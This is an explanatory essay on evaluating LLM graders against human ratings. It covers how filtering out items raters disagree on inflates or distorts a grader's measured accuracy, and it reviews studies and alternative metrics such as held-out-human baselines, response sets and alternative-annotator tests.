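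Some causes of human disagreement do not affect a grader. A tired rater may mislabel an easy item, and dropping that item only removes a labeling error. Raters may also disagree because some lack specialist knowledge that the grader has. But a grader's bias toward long answers can cause errors on items that all raters find obvious.

If the grader is more accurate on the responses that people find hard, the filter makes it look worse than it is. If the grader's two accuracies in the example were swapped, it would be right on 65% of the responses that people find easy and 98% of those they find hard. Its true accuracy would still be 81.5%, but it would score 71.7% on the responses where two people agree.

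### Mistakes that people and graders share

In the cases so far, a wrong human label has usually counted against the grader, but it counts in the grader's favour when both make the same mistake. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) showed in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that the effect depends on the type of mistake. They generated 3,000 items with known true labels, simulated a human coder who made errors, and trained a classifier on 2,000 of the coder's labels. They then scored the classifier on the other 1,000 items against both the coder's labels and the truth. When the coder's errors were random, the classifier did better against the truth than against the coder. When the coder overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, and at low agreement its measured accuracy was too high. If the true pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8,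 which many researchers treat as safe.

An LLM grader that works from a prompt alone does not learn from the validation labels in this way. It can still misread an item the same way people do if the rubric misleads both or both have the same bias. Keeping only the items where raters agree leaves these shared errors in place. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied human and model ratings of classroom teaching. One family of models reached "super-human" results by standard measures, but methods that accounted for unreliable labels revealed spurious correlations and racial biases in the ratings of both models and people.

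Shared mistakes also make it unreliable to recheck the human label only where the grader disagrees with it. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked cases in which two models disagreed with the annotators. The annotators had been wrong in 10 of 35 cases for o3-mini and 13 of 31 for GPT-4o. Correcting those labels would raise the models' accuracy to 87.5% and 91%, respectively. The paper calls that conclusion premature because nobody had checked the cases in which a model and the annotators agreed, though it speculates that joint mistakes there are very rare or nonexistent.

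Errors that the human rater and the grader share may be rare on easy material. In the 20,000-response example, one rater and the grader are both wrong on 1,052 responses, nearly all of them hard. If the developer corrected every label that the grader disputed and no others, the grader would still be counted as correct on those 1,052, and its measured accuracy would be 86.8% instead of the true 81.5%.

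The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* describes a simulation with 100 documents. Two simulated people, each right 80% of the time, label every document, and a third settles their disagreements. An LLM slightly worse than the people has a true sensitivity of 77%. It scores 63% against the combined human labels and 79% after the true label replaces every combined label that differs from the LLM's. The two-point excess is small for so few documents, but such corrections can never push the score below the true value, because they fix every human mistake that counted against the LLM and leave in place the mistakes it shared with the humans, which still count as correct.

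### Simulated validation with poor human labels

Song and colleagues used large-scale Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a procedure many times on randomly generated data, to study the general problem. Real validation studies never observe the true labels, but in a simulation researchers can set them and measure how far an automated method's score against imperfect human coding differs from its score against the truth. Song and colleagues found a substantially greater risk of misjudging a method's performance when researchers had not ensured the quality of the human labels. According to the course tutorial *Validating Automated Content Analysis*, they recommend a validation sample of more than 1,300 documents, more than one coder, and a reliability of at least 0.7.

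A team whose agreement falls short of 0.7 could reach it by deleting the contested documents, because the coders agree on all the rest. Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023), in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, simulated the effect of this deletion. Five artificial coders labelled documents, 20% of which truly belonged to the category of interest. The researchers trained and tested a simple classifier on labels from one coder per document, on majority votes, or only on documents with full agreement. They also tested it on separate documents whose true labels they knew.

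Testing the classifier only on items where all coders agreed overstated its F1, and by more when the coders were less reliable. When alpha was 0.4 and the coders shared systematic errors, the measured F1 was on average 0.15 to 0.2 too high, and in some runs as much as 0.5. Using one coder or a majority vote instead slightly understated F1. Oschatz and colleagues suggest that full agreement inflates the score because it leaves only simple, indisputable cases. They recommend one coder per document or the majority rule, to keep borderline cases in the test set.

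Those amounts do not carry over directly to LLM graders. The simulated classifier also trained on the filtered documents, so it was applied to the full range without having trained on any contested cases. A developer who filters only the validation sample leaves the grader unchanged.

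## How large the difference is in measured data

Simulations such as the one by Oschatz and colleagues set item difficulty in advance. With real data, researchers who have kept every rater's vote can group items by how far people agreed and score the grader on each group. In most LLM results that include plain match rates, keeping only the unanimous items raises the match rate by three to seven percentage points. Chance-corrected scores change less predictably and sometimes fall.

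### Match rates at each level of agreement

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) regrouped several existing datasets this way in *Beyond Correlation*. The largest are MNLI and SNLI, in which people read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A grader makes a similar judgement when it checks a summary against its source. Five people labelled each item. The researchers sampled 20 answers per item from Claude 3 Sonnet and compared the most frequent answer with the human majority label.

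In the first of MNLI's two parts, all five people agreed on 58% of items, and Sonnet matched them on 89% of those. Where one person dissented (25% of items), it matched the majority 78% of the time. On the remaining 16%, where at most three people chose the same label, it matched 61%. The rounded shares add up to 99%, so the weighted average is

(0.58 × 89 + 0.25 × 78 + 0.16 × 61) / 0.99 = 81.7

which agrees with the 82% that the researchers report for all items. A developer who kept only the unanimous items would report 89%, a gain of seven points.

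The next table gives the same comparison for six sets of labels. Llama 3 70B was the grader in the last three. Where a dataset has several lower bands, the "other items" column combines them.

| Data | Share of items with most agreement | Match on those | Match on other items | Match on all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, first part | 58% | 89% | 71% | 82% | +7 |
| MNLI, second part | 60% | 90% | 71% | 83% | +7 |
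| SNLI | 55% | 80% | 71% | 76% | +4 |
| QAGS (are summaries factually consistent?) | 66% | 94% | 74% | 87% | +7 |
| Topical Chat (does a reply use a given fact?) | 93% | 96% | 50% | 93% | +3 |
| DICES (are chatbot conversations safe?) | 23% | 34% | 40% | 39% | −5 |

Sonnet matched the majority label on about 71% of the contested items in all three sentence datasets. Dropping those items raises accuracy less on SNLI because Sonnet also made more mistakes on its unanimous items. A better grader can therefore show more inflation. If a newer model matched 99% of the unanimous items in the first part of MNLI but still only 71% of the contested ones, dropping the contested items would add almost 12 points. Sonnet's lower accuracy on contested items may also be partly due to unreliable majority labels.

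An item can be hard for a model even when people agree on it unanimously. In one SNLI item, the first sentence describes two women embracing and the second says that men are fighting outside a deli. All five people chose "contradiction", but the small model Llama 3.1 8B consistently chose "neutral".

The share of contested items also affects comparisons between benchmarks. Llama matched the human majority 97% of the time on another Topical Chat question, whether a reply is understandable, and 87% of the time on QAGS. But human raters were unanimous on 97% of the Topical Chat replies and only 66% of the QAGS summaries. On unanimous items alone, the gap shrinks from ten points to three (97% against 94%). A score on agreed items is useful here because it compares the grader on similar material.

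DICES shows the opposite pattern. It contains 350 conversations with chatbots, each rated for safety by more than 100 people, so no conversation had complete agreement. Llama matched the majority on 43% of the conversations that divided people most, but on only 34% of those where at least 80% of raters agreed. On the latter group its alpha was −0.41, well below chance. A grader that applies a different standard from the raters will score worst where the raters agree most, and filtering for agreement would have lowered Llama's score here. Elangovan and colleagues note that the result needs much deeper investigation. They reused other researchers' prompts without tuning them for each model, so none of these figures is the best the models could do.

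### How the contested share changes the result

Studies of offensive language from before LLM graders became common tested trained classifiers and found a steeper fall. For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected labels from five crowd workers for each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. They selected many tweets they expected to be difficult, so the workers were unanimous on only 42% and split three to two on 28%. They then trained a classifier based on BERT, an early language model, using tweets with at most one dissenter. Its F1 was 0.86 on unanimous test tweets, 0.77 on tweets with one dissenter and 0.57 on three-to-two splits.

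Careless labelling explains little of this. The researchers hid a tweet with a known answer in every batch of five and removed workers who got fewer than 70% of these right. The narrow majorities also contained real information. A classifier trained only on three-to-two tweets reached an F1 of 0.64 on the full range of test tweets, but only 0.51 when the researchers replaced the majority labels in its training data with random ones. The researchers read the tweets and found that many lacked context, expressed anger at nobody in particular or asked rhetorical questions.

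Leonardelli and colleagues suspected that the popular benchmark from OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive tweets, contained too few tweets that raters disagree on. Most entries had scored above 0.90. The researchers had five people relabel 1,173 of the test tweets. All five agreed on 76% of the tweets, one dissented on 15%, and they split three to two on 10%. The researchers then scored 81 of the competition entries on each group. The average F1 was 0.915 on the unanimous tweets, 0.817 on those with one dissenter and 0.656 on those split three to two.

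From these three averages, we can roughly estimate how the same entries would score on a different mix of tweets, although F1 scores do not average exactly. Weighted by the OffensEval shares, the entries score about 0.88, and reporting only the unanimous tweets would add four points. Weighted by the shares in the researchers' own, harder collection, they score about 0.81, and the same filter would add ten points. Applying an inflation figure from one dataset to another therefore requires knowing how many items are contested in each. The OffensEval mix may be close to the usual one on Twitter, because the researchers estimated that annotators would split three to two on 12% of the 400,000 tweets they first gathered.

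A later competition covered four datasets, including those tweets, Arabic posts about women and abusive messages to chatbots. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, report that the F1 of the 14 best entries fell sharply as annotator agreement fell. On items where only 40% to 60% of annotators chose the same label, the entries were wrong 46% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of those errors were unavoidable, because the organisers picked the reference label at random when the annotators' votes tied, and no system can match a random label more than half the time on average.

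Whether a split vote should count against a classifier depends partly on why the annotators disagreed. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a metric that separates stable opinions from noise in crowd-sourced data, according to a summary by Leonardelli and colleagues. If two of five annotators hold a lasting view that differs from the others', some people will consider the classifier wrong whichever label it outputs.

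### Why chance-corrected scores can fall

In a more recent test of LLM judges, He et al. reanalysed three software engineering benchmarks. One contains commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to a program. Six volunteers rated 400 of these messages from 0 to 4 on how well each explained what had changed and, separately, why. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating.

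For "what", all six volunteers gave the same rating to 8.5% of the messages. GPT-4's alpha was 0.87 on those messages and 0.41 on all 400, so an agreement filter would more than double its alpha. For "why", the volunteers were unanimous on 21% of the messages. GPT-4's alpha was 0.58 on those and 0.75 on all 400, so the filter would lower it.

The cause may be the spread of the ratings. Kowalska and colleagues used the dogs' eyes to show that kappa falls when nearly all items have the same label, even if the match rate stays the same. Alpha behaves the same way.

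Elangovan and colleagues looked at 52 MT-Bench comparisons between answers from GPT-3.5 and Alpaca-13B, a weak early chatbot, with GPT-4 as the grader. GPT-4 matched the human majority on 77% of all 52 comparisons and on 85% of the 26 where people were unanimous. Alpha fell from 0.32 to −0.05, because people preferred GPT-3.5 in 92% of the unanimous comparisons, which left little variation for GPT-4 to predict.

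A fall in alpha on agreed items therefore does not mean that the grader matched a smaller share of them. He and colleagues report alphas for the commit messages but no plain match rates, so GPT-4 may well have matched a larger share of the unanimous "why" ratings than of the others. The formula for how much a filter raises the match rate also does not apply to alpha, because the alpha of a whole sample is not the average of its groups' alphas. For "why", the three groups' alphas (0.58, 0.76 and 0.63) have a weighted average of 0.66, but the alpha for all messages is 0.75. Mixing the groups widens the spread of ratings, so the same mistakes lower alpha less.

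The spread of ratings among unanimous items depends on where on the scale people tend to agree. Elangovan and colleagues found that people rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 agreed more at the two ends of the scale than in the middle. If the unanimous items lie at both ends, their ratings are far apart and alpha tends to rise, but if nearly all lie at one end, alpha tends to fall. The choice of statistic can also reverse the result. On the same summaries, Mistral Large 2's alpha fell from 0.49 overall to 0.35 on the 12% that were unanimous, while its rank correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

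The other two benchmarks used by He and colleagues contain ratings of code summaries and code readability. The researchers also ran three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, with the prompts from the original studies. Each cell in the table below shows alpha on all items, followed by alpha on items with high agreement. High agreement means unanimity, except for readability, where it means that at least five of nine raters gave the median rating. The original judge was GPT-4-turbo for code summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

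| Criterion | High-agreement share | Original judge | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary adequacy, Java | 51% | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.68 | 0.49 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.58 |
| Summary adequacy, Python | 32% | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Summary conciseness, Java | 64% | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.15 → 0.10 | 0.24 → 0.25 | −0.01 → −0.06 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | 43% | 0.32 → 0.18 | 0.38 → 0.34 | 0.44 → 0.35 | 0.21 → 0.13 |
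| Summary fluency, Java | 48% | 0.22 → 0.44 | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.21 → 0.31 | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| Summary fluency, Python | 30% | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.37 → 0.40 | 0.33 → 0.39 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| Commit message, what | 8.5% | 0.41 → 0.87 | 0.54 → 0.81 | 0.47 → 0.80 | 0.45 → 0.74 |
| Commit message, why | 21% | 0.75 → 0.58 | 0.60 → −0.03 | 0.64 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.04 |
| Code readability | 48% | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.18 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.41 | 0.17 → 0.37 |

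Alpha is higher on the high-agreement items in 23 of the 36 cells and lower in 12. The filter raises every judge's score for "what" and adequacy but lowers it for "why". The researchers attribute the very low "why" scores of the newer models on unanimous messages to skewed ratings.

The newer models were not reliably better judges. When scored on all items, each beat the original judge on at most four of the nine criteria. Filtering would also have changed some rankings. For readability, Mistral Large had the highest alpha of the four on all code samples but the lowest on those with high agreement. Some results are also uncertain because the groups were small. For example, raters were unanimous on "what" for only 34 commit messages.

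### When graders seem to outperform people

Contested items can also make a grader look good, though in a different way. Three people rated each code summary, and all three gave different adequacy ratings on 23 of the Java summaries and 68 of the Python ones. On these summaries, He and colleagues found that the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero (alpha 0.03 and −0.02), while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median was 0.45 and 0.41. A reader could conclude that the model judges difficult summaries better than a person does.

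Comparing a model's agreement with the human median to the humans' agreement with one another favors the model, because a median of several ratings is steadier than any single rating and so easier to agree with. For a fairer comparison, the researchers used a "held-out-human baseline", taking out each human rater in turn and scoring that person against the median of the others. This matters most on the 200 commit messages with the least agreement about "why". GPT-4's alpha with the median was 0.63, against 0.40 among the volunteers. A held-out volunteer scored 0.57, which reduces GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to a statistically insignificant 0.06. On readability, Mistral Large appeared to beat the raters across all the code samples, by 0.28 to 0.23, but a held-out rater scored 0.40.

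The baseline does not remove the second problem, which is how items were selected for the contested group. Suppose three people rate a summary 2, 3 and 5. A model that gives a 3 matches their median exactly. The person who gave a 2 is compared with a median of 4 from the other two, and the person who gave a 5 with a median of 2.5. The summary is in the group only because these ratings are far apart, so the raters are bound to agree poorly with one another, while the model's rating played no part in the selection.

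To measure this effect, He and colleagues scored a held-out person in the model's place. They subtracted that person's alpha from the baseline for the other two raters, so a negative gap favours the judge. The held-out person's gap was −0.48 on the Java summaries and −0.39 on the Python ones. GPT-4-turbo's gaps, on the same summaries and against the same two people, were smaller, at −0.26 and −0.30. An ordinary rater therefore appears even more "superhuman" than the model just because that rater was left out of the selection.

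Each commit message had six volunteer raters, so the researchers could use different ratings for selection and scoring. Three volunteers' ratings determined which messages were contested, and the other three provided the human baseline and the reference for GPT-4. Averaged over all 20 ways of dividing the six, GPT-4's lead on contested "why" ratings was only 0.03. When the researchers compared GPT-4 with the volunteers one by one, its lead was a small but significant 0.07, though that comparison used the same ratings to select and score the messages.

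Elangovan and colleagues simulated two human raters and a program that picks labels at random. They found that the random labels could seem to match human performance, and that the program's weakness became obvious only as the two raters agreed on a larger share of items.

The same effect can make a grader look equal to people on a whole dataset. In the first part of MNLI, Sonnet's alpha with the human majority was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the people. On the unanimous items, its alpha was 0.83 and theirs was 1, but this comparison is unfair to the grader because people who agree on every item have an alpha of 1 by definition. He et al. also corrected for this, by scoring a held-out volunteer on the commit messages that were unanimous among the other five. The held-out volunteer scored 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", and GPT-4 was still significantly worse. Over all items, the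 held-out volunteer scored 0.03 to 0.30 higher than the original judge on all nine criteria, although the difference on readability was not statistically significant.

Contested items can lower a grader's match rate but make it look better in a comparison with people. If a developer calculates the match rate on agreed items but compares the grader with people on the whole sample, both choices may favour the grader.

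He and colleagues also propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, that gives contested items less weight instead of deleting them. An item's weight is the average distance between random ratings and the human ratings, minus the average distance between the human ratings themselves, or zero if that is negative. If ratings from 1 to 5 are equally common overall, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0. A judge scores 0 if its ratings are no closer to the human ratings than random ones are, and 1 if they are as close as the human ratings are to one another. The weighting works as a gradual agreement filter, so the score mostly describes the clearer messages. The half of the messages with the least agreement on "why" received 17% of the weight. The researchers recommend reporting the score alongside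 the results for each level of agreement.

### Errors that fall on contested items

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a list of criteria and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without any explanation. From each of seven sets of items with rating scales, they took the 12 errors Jev made with the highest confidence. Six of the sets had several human raters per item, and 62 of the 72 errors from those sets (86%) were on items on which the raters had disagreed.

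Dropping the split items would have hidden 62 of those 72 confident errors, or 86%. That share is less surprising if split items were common, and the paper's other figures suggest they were. In one set of chatbot replies, each rater matched the others on every unanimous item, on 34% of split items and on 62% overall, which implies that about 58% of items were split. The same calculation gives about 47% for a second set. In a set of learners' essays with two raters, 47% of the average scores fell halfway between two levels, which can happen only if the raters differ. If half the items in all six sets were split, chance would put 36 of the 72 errors on split items. The observed 62 is still well above that.

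The 72 errors are also an unrepresentative sample, because they are the most confident mistakes of one unusual model. They also exclude the two sets with yes-or-no criteria, one of which came from HealthBench, a benchmark of chatbot answers to health questions.

A second LLM would rarely have caught these mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's answers on all 84 confident errors with those of three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The judges repeated Jev's answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. On split items, the human label may have been doubtful and the models' answer defensible. The researchers point out that rater disagreement cannot explain the repeated errors on unanimous items, which may come from the models' shared tendencies or from rules that the human raters followed but the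 written criteria omitted.

### The parallel in medical testing

Medical researchers call a closely related problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test looks more accurate when evaluators try it only on people who are obviously ill or obviously healthy. Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cases of a disease and 60% of early ones. A study of advanced cases alone would report a sensitivity of 95%, but in a clinic where half of the cases are early, the test's sensitivity would be 77.5%.

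The medical case most resembles LLM grading when a panel of doctors decides who has the disease and the evaluators drop the patients on whom the doctors disagree. Evaluators can often add those patients back later, because a biopsy or a few months of follow-up may show whether they were ill. There may never be such a test for a chatbot's borderline answer to a dangerous question, and people may continue to disagree about whether the answer was harmful.

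## What counts as a right grade when people disagree

An accuracy figure for contested items makes sense only if those items have right answers, and the best argument for dropping them is that many do not. Suppose that 60% of all suitable raters would call a certain response harmful and 40% would call it harmless. The majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it harmful about 65% of the time and harmless about 35% of the time. With five raters, the majority will still call it harmless about 32% of the time. The grader's answer is the same in every case, so its score on the item depends on which raters the developer hired. Hiring hundreds of raters would make the label more stable but would show only which opinion is more common. On this view, scoring a grader on such items adds random noise to the measurement, and a fair test leaves them out, as Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommended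 for hard items.

The argument holds for some items, but an agreement filter is a poor way to find them. Three raters will agree by chance on 28% of responses like the one above, and the filter keeps those as agreed items. It also removes 14% of responses that 95% of people would label the same way, because the three raters split on them.

A grade can be wrong even when an item has no single right grade. If raters give a summary 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, a grade of 1 is a mistake. The grader's labels for items that raters disagree on also count towards the reported harm rate. If 5% of responses truly have no right label, the developer can say so and report accuracy for the other 95%.

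### Why raters disagree

Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because information is missing, because the criteria are vague, or because they understood everything and still differ for defensible reasons. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, studied the causes of disagreement in MD-Agreement, a set of tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. A trained linguist read 2,574 contested tweets and assigned each its most probable cause.

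| Main cause | Typical case | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | Casual swearing, divisive politics | 1,699 | 66.0% |
| Ambiguity | Sarcasm, metaphor, rhetorical questions | 503 | 19.5% |
| Missing information | One message cut from a longer thread | 360 | 14.0% |
| Sloppy annotation | An obviously harmless tweet marked offensive | 12 | 0.5% |

Carelessness explains almost none of the disagreement here, probably because the original project had already removed unreliable workers. The other shares are less certain. The linguist inferred the causes from the tweets without asking the raters, and a second linguist who labelled 200 of the tweets reached a kappa of only 0.59 with the first linguist. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, and the table includes only the first cause for each.

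The scheme has no category for vague criteria, but they may cause some of the disagreement under "subjectivity". Swearing was a very frequent cause, because some raters find a casual swear word offensive and others don't. A clear rule on whether casual swearing counts as offensive would probably settle the disagreement over some of the tweets in the 66%.

If a rater made a careless mistake, a second look settles the disagreement. If the text lacks necessary information, raters need to see the rest of the thread, because an expert who sees only the same text also has to guess. Experts help when raters lack knowledge, for example about whether a drug dose is dangerous. A clearer rubric helps when the criteria are vague, as it did when Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one set of rules. It can also impose an answer where people differ for good reasons, for instance by declaring every swear word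 offensive. A developer can fairly score a grader against that rule, but the rule does not show that the people who disagreed were mistaken.

Two clear rules can also give different answers for the same text. *Whose truth is it anyway* asked people what position a party took in sentences such as one in which Democrats say the tax system "should be implemented differently". Under a strict definition, the sentence takes no stance because it doesn't state a direction. Under a lenient one, readers may infer a direction from what they know about the party. The paper scored the answers under both definitions.

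Researchers can separate stable differences between raters from noise by having the same people label the same items again. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues for comparing how often raters agree with one another with how often each rater repeats their own labels. If raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, the task is probably hard or they labelled carelessly. If they repeat their own answers but still disagree with one another, they probably hold different views or understand the rubric differently.

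Some disagreements between raters depend on which group they belong to. One dataset in the 2023 competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues contains 1,120 tweets about immigration and Brexit. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three people in a control group labelled each tweet for hate speech. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants had marked the tweet as hateful and the control group had not. Random errors would have produced disagreements in both directions. An agreement filter would remove all of these tweets, so they could not be used to check whether a grader consistently agrees with one group.

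### Letting raters mark every defensible answer

Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose a standard for items on which a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. They break validation down into three choices:

- **How raters answer.** In the usual "forced choice", each rater picks one label. With a "response set", each rater marks every label they consider reasonable.
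- **How to combine the answers.** Forced choices yield a majority label or a label distribution, which is the share of raters who picked each label. Response sets yield the share of raters who accept each label, and these shares can add up to more than 100%. A developer can also turn them into a list of acceptable labels by setting a minimum share.
- **How to measure agreement.** A match rate or kappa suits a majority label. For a distribution, researchers use measures of distance between two sets of probabilities. For response sets, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the squared difference between the human and grader acceptance rates, averaged over items.

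These choices change a grader's score on this tweet from MD-Agreement: "This is why so many people think Germans are the worst tourist". Three of its five raters called it offensive, so the majority label is "offensive" and a grader that answers "not offensive" gets no credit.

The label distribution is 60% to 40%, so the same answer matches two raters in five and could earn a credit of 0.4. The competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues mainly used cross-entropy, which compares a system's probabilities with the raters' distribution. Lower scores are better. On this tweet, a system that gives "offensive" a probability of 60% would score 0.67, and one that gives it 99% would score 1.85.

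The five votes alone do not determine which answers are acceptable, even if the rule is that at least half the raters must accept a label. Suppose the raters are flexible: the two who chose "not offensive" would also accept "offensive", and one of the other three would also accept "not offensive". Then 100% accept "offensive" and 60% accept "not offensive", so both labels are acceptable. If the raters are firm and each accepts only their own choice, the rates are 60% and 40%, and only "offensive" is acceptable. The table gives the sum of the squared differences for three possible graders.

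| Labels the grader accepts | Error if raters are flexible | Error if raters are firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Only "offensive" | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Only "not offensive" | 1.16 | 0.72 |

The grader that accepts both labels is best if the raters are flexible, and the one that accepts only "offensive" is best if they are firm. The raters' votes are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from forced-choice data alone which grader is better.

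Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, including summary quality and the MNLI and SNLI sentence pairs. They had several commercial LLMs answer in both formats. The human data contained only forced choices, so they simulated human response sets, varying how often a rater who chose the negative label would also accept the positive one. They then selected the best judge by each agreement measure and checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property is.

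The usual forced-choice procedure selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In one case, a forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo to judge whether summaries were fluent, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many were. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of bias. On SNLI, however, kappa identified the best judge in one of the settings tested.

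The 31% is a maximum, and it depends on simulated human answers. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until about 20% to 30% of the raters who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. Collecting both forced-choice and response-set answers for 100 items recovered most of the benefit. The researchers also suggest avoiding the problem where possible by giving raters a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option.

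Response sets work best when individual raters are willing to accept more than one answer. If three raters accept only "harmful" and two accept only "harmless", the acceptance rates are the same as the vote shares, and the developer still has to decide whether 40% is enough to make "harmless" an acceptable answer.

### Comparing the grader with another rater

Calderon and colleagues avoid the need for a right answer by asking whether a grader represents the panel about as well as its own members do. Their alternative annotator test leaves out one rater at a time. On each item, it compares how often the grader matches the remaining raters with how often the left-out rater does. The better match wins, and a tie counts for both. Over all items, this gives the grader's advantage rate, ρ_f, and the rater's, ρ_h. The grader beats that rater if a statistical test supports

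ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using an LLM. After a correction for running several tests, the grader passes if it beats at least half the raters. In ten datasets, at least one LLM passed on nine.

When five raters split three to two, or three raters split two to one, even a grader that answered at random would never lose to a rater in this test. If a grader calls the tweet about Germans "not offensive", it ties with all five raters. When the test leaves out a rater who gave the same answer, that rater and the grader match the others equally often. When it leaves out one who answered "offensive", the remaining four are evenly split, so the grader and the omitted rater each match two of them. If the grader answers "offensive", it ties with the three raters who gave that answer and beats the other two. On a tweet that all five raters had called offensive, a grader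 that answered "not offensive" would lose to all five.

The test also requires the same raters to label every item, and MD-Agreement used more than 800 people who each labelled only some of the tweets. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the grader's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The grader passes only if, in at least 95% of the draws, the mixed panel's alpha is higher than the human panel's or falls short of it by less than a margin of

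0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

The margin is 0.04 when human alpha is 0.60, but 0.09 when alpha is 0.10, nearly as large as alpha itself. A rough calculation shows how a random grader could pass with a margin that large. Replacing one of three raters with a random grader makes two of the three pairwise comparisons random, so alpha falls to about a third of its former value. Starting from 0.60, alpha falls by 0.40, far more than the margin. Starting from 0.10, it falls by about 0.07, which is within the margin. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random grader never passed when human alpha was above 0.1 but began to pass below that level. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

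They tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. DICES is the dataset of chatbot safety conversations where Llama scored worst on the items people agreed on most. Human alpha on DICES was 0.20, and 10 of the 11 models lowered it.

For one dataset, CIFAR-10H, the researchers knew what each photograph showed, so they could compare the test's results with the truth. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when raters are mostly right, as they were on 94% of these images. It is weaker evidence that the test works for harmful or offensive language, where raters may disagree because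 they hold different standards.

The test also favours the majority view. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different standards, a grader that followed the larger group often passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did if the larger group dominated. They suggest testing each group separately, which requires at least three labels per item from every group. Even then, a pass means only that the grader can stand in for a typical member of that group.

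### When a panel agrees but may be wrong

*Whose truth is it anyway* warns that coders may agree because they share a background. If everyone on a panel has similar politics, their agreement may reflect the choice of panel more than the text. The paper raises this as a conceptual possibility, and its experiments, with about 2,000 people in each of the Netherlands and the United States, give it only weak support. People's ideological distance from a party had practically no effect on whether they identified its stance correctly. For vaguely worded sentences, the effects were small and differed between the two countries.

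The experiments give stronger evidence of a different problem, which is that raters can agree on a wrong answer. When people saw which party was speaking, about 85% inferred a stance from the vague sentences, although under a strict definition the sentences contain none. At that rate, three randomly chosen people would all see a stance 61% of the time and would all see none 0.3% of the time. An agreement filter would therefore keep such a sentence mainly when all three were wrong under the strict definition. They were not necessarily careless, because the question did not spell out that definition.

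Two panels can also each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Scores from one LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

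One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The LLM predicted the crowd's ratings at least as well as the experts' average did, so its low score does not point to a weakness particular to LLMs. Filtering either panel for agreement would not have revealed the conflict between experts and crowd, because each panel was reliable on its own.

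A reason to prefer the experts for comparing summarisation systems is that their ratings depended more on which system wrote the summary. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowd's, which is no more than chance would produce. The crowd's ratings depended more on the source article. This does not prove that the experts were right. They rated in two rounds and could see one another's scores before the second, which may have raised their agreement. Narayanan does not identify why the panels differed and concludes only that they are not interchangeable.

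Developers sometimes replace the human panel with several LLMs and treat their consensus as the reference. That would be strong evidence if the models made independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, on pairs of answers with known preferences. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. The researchers convert this into an effective number of judges:

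n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges are then worth about 3.5 independent ones in terms of statistical precision, though this figure does not predict how accurate their majority vote will be.

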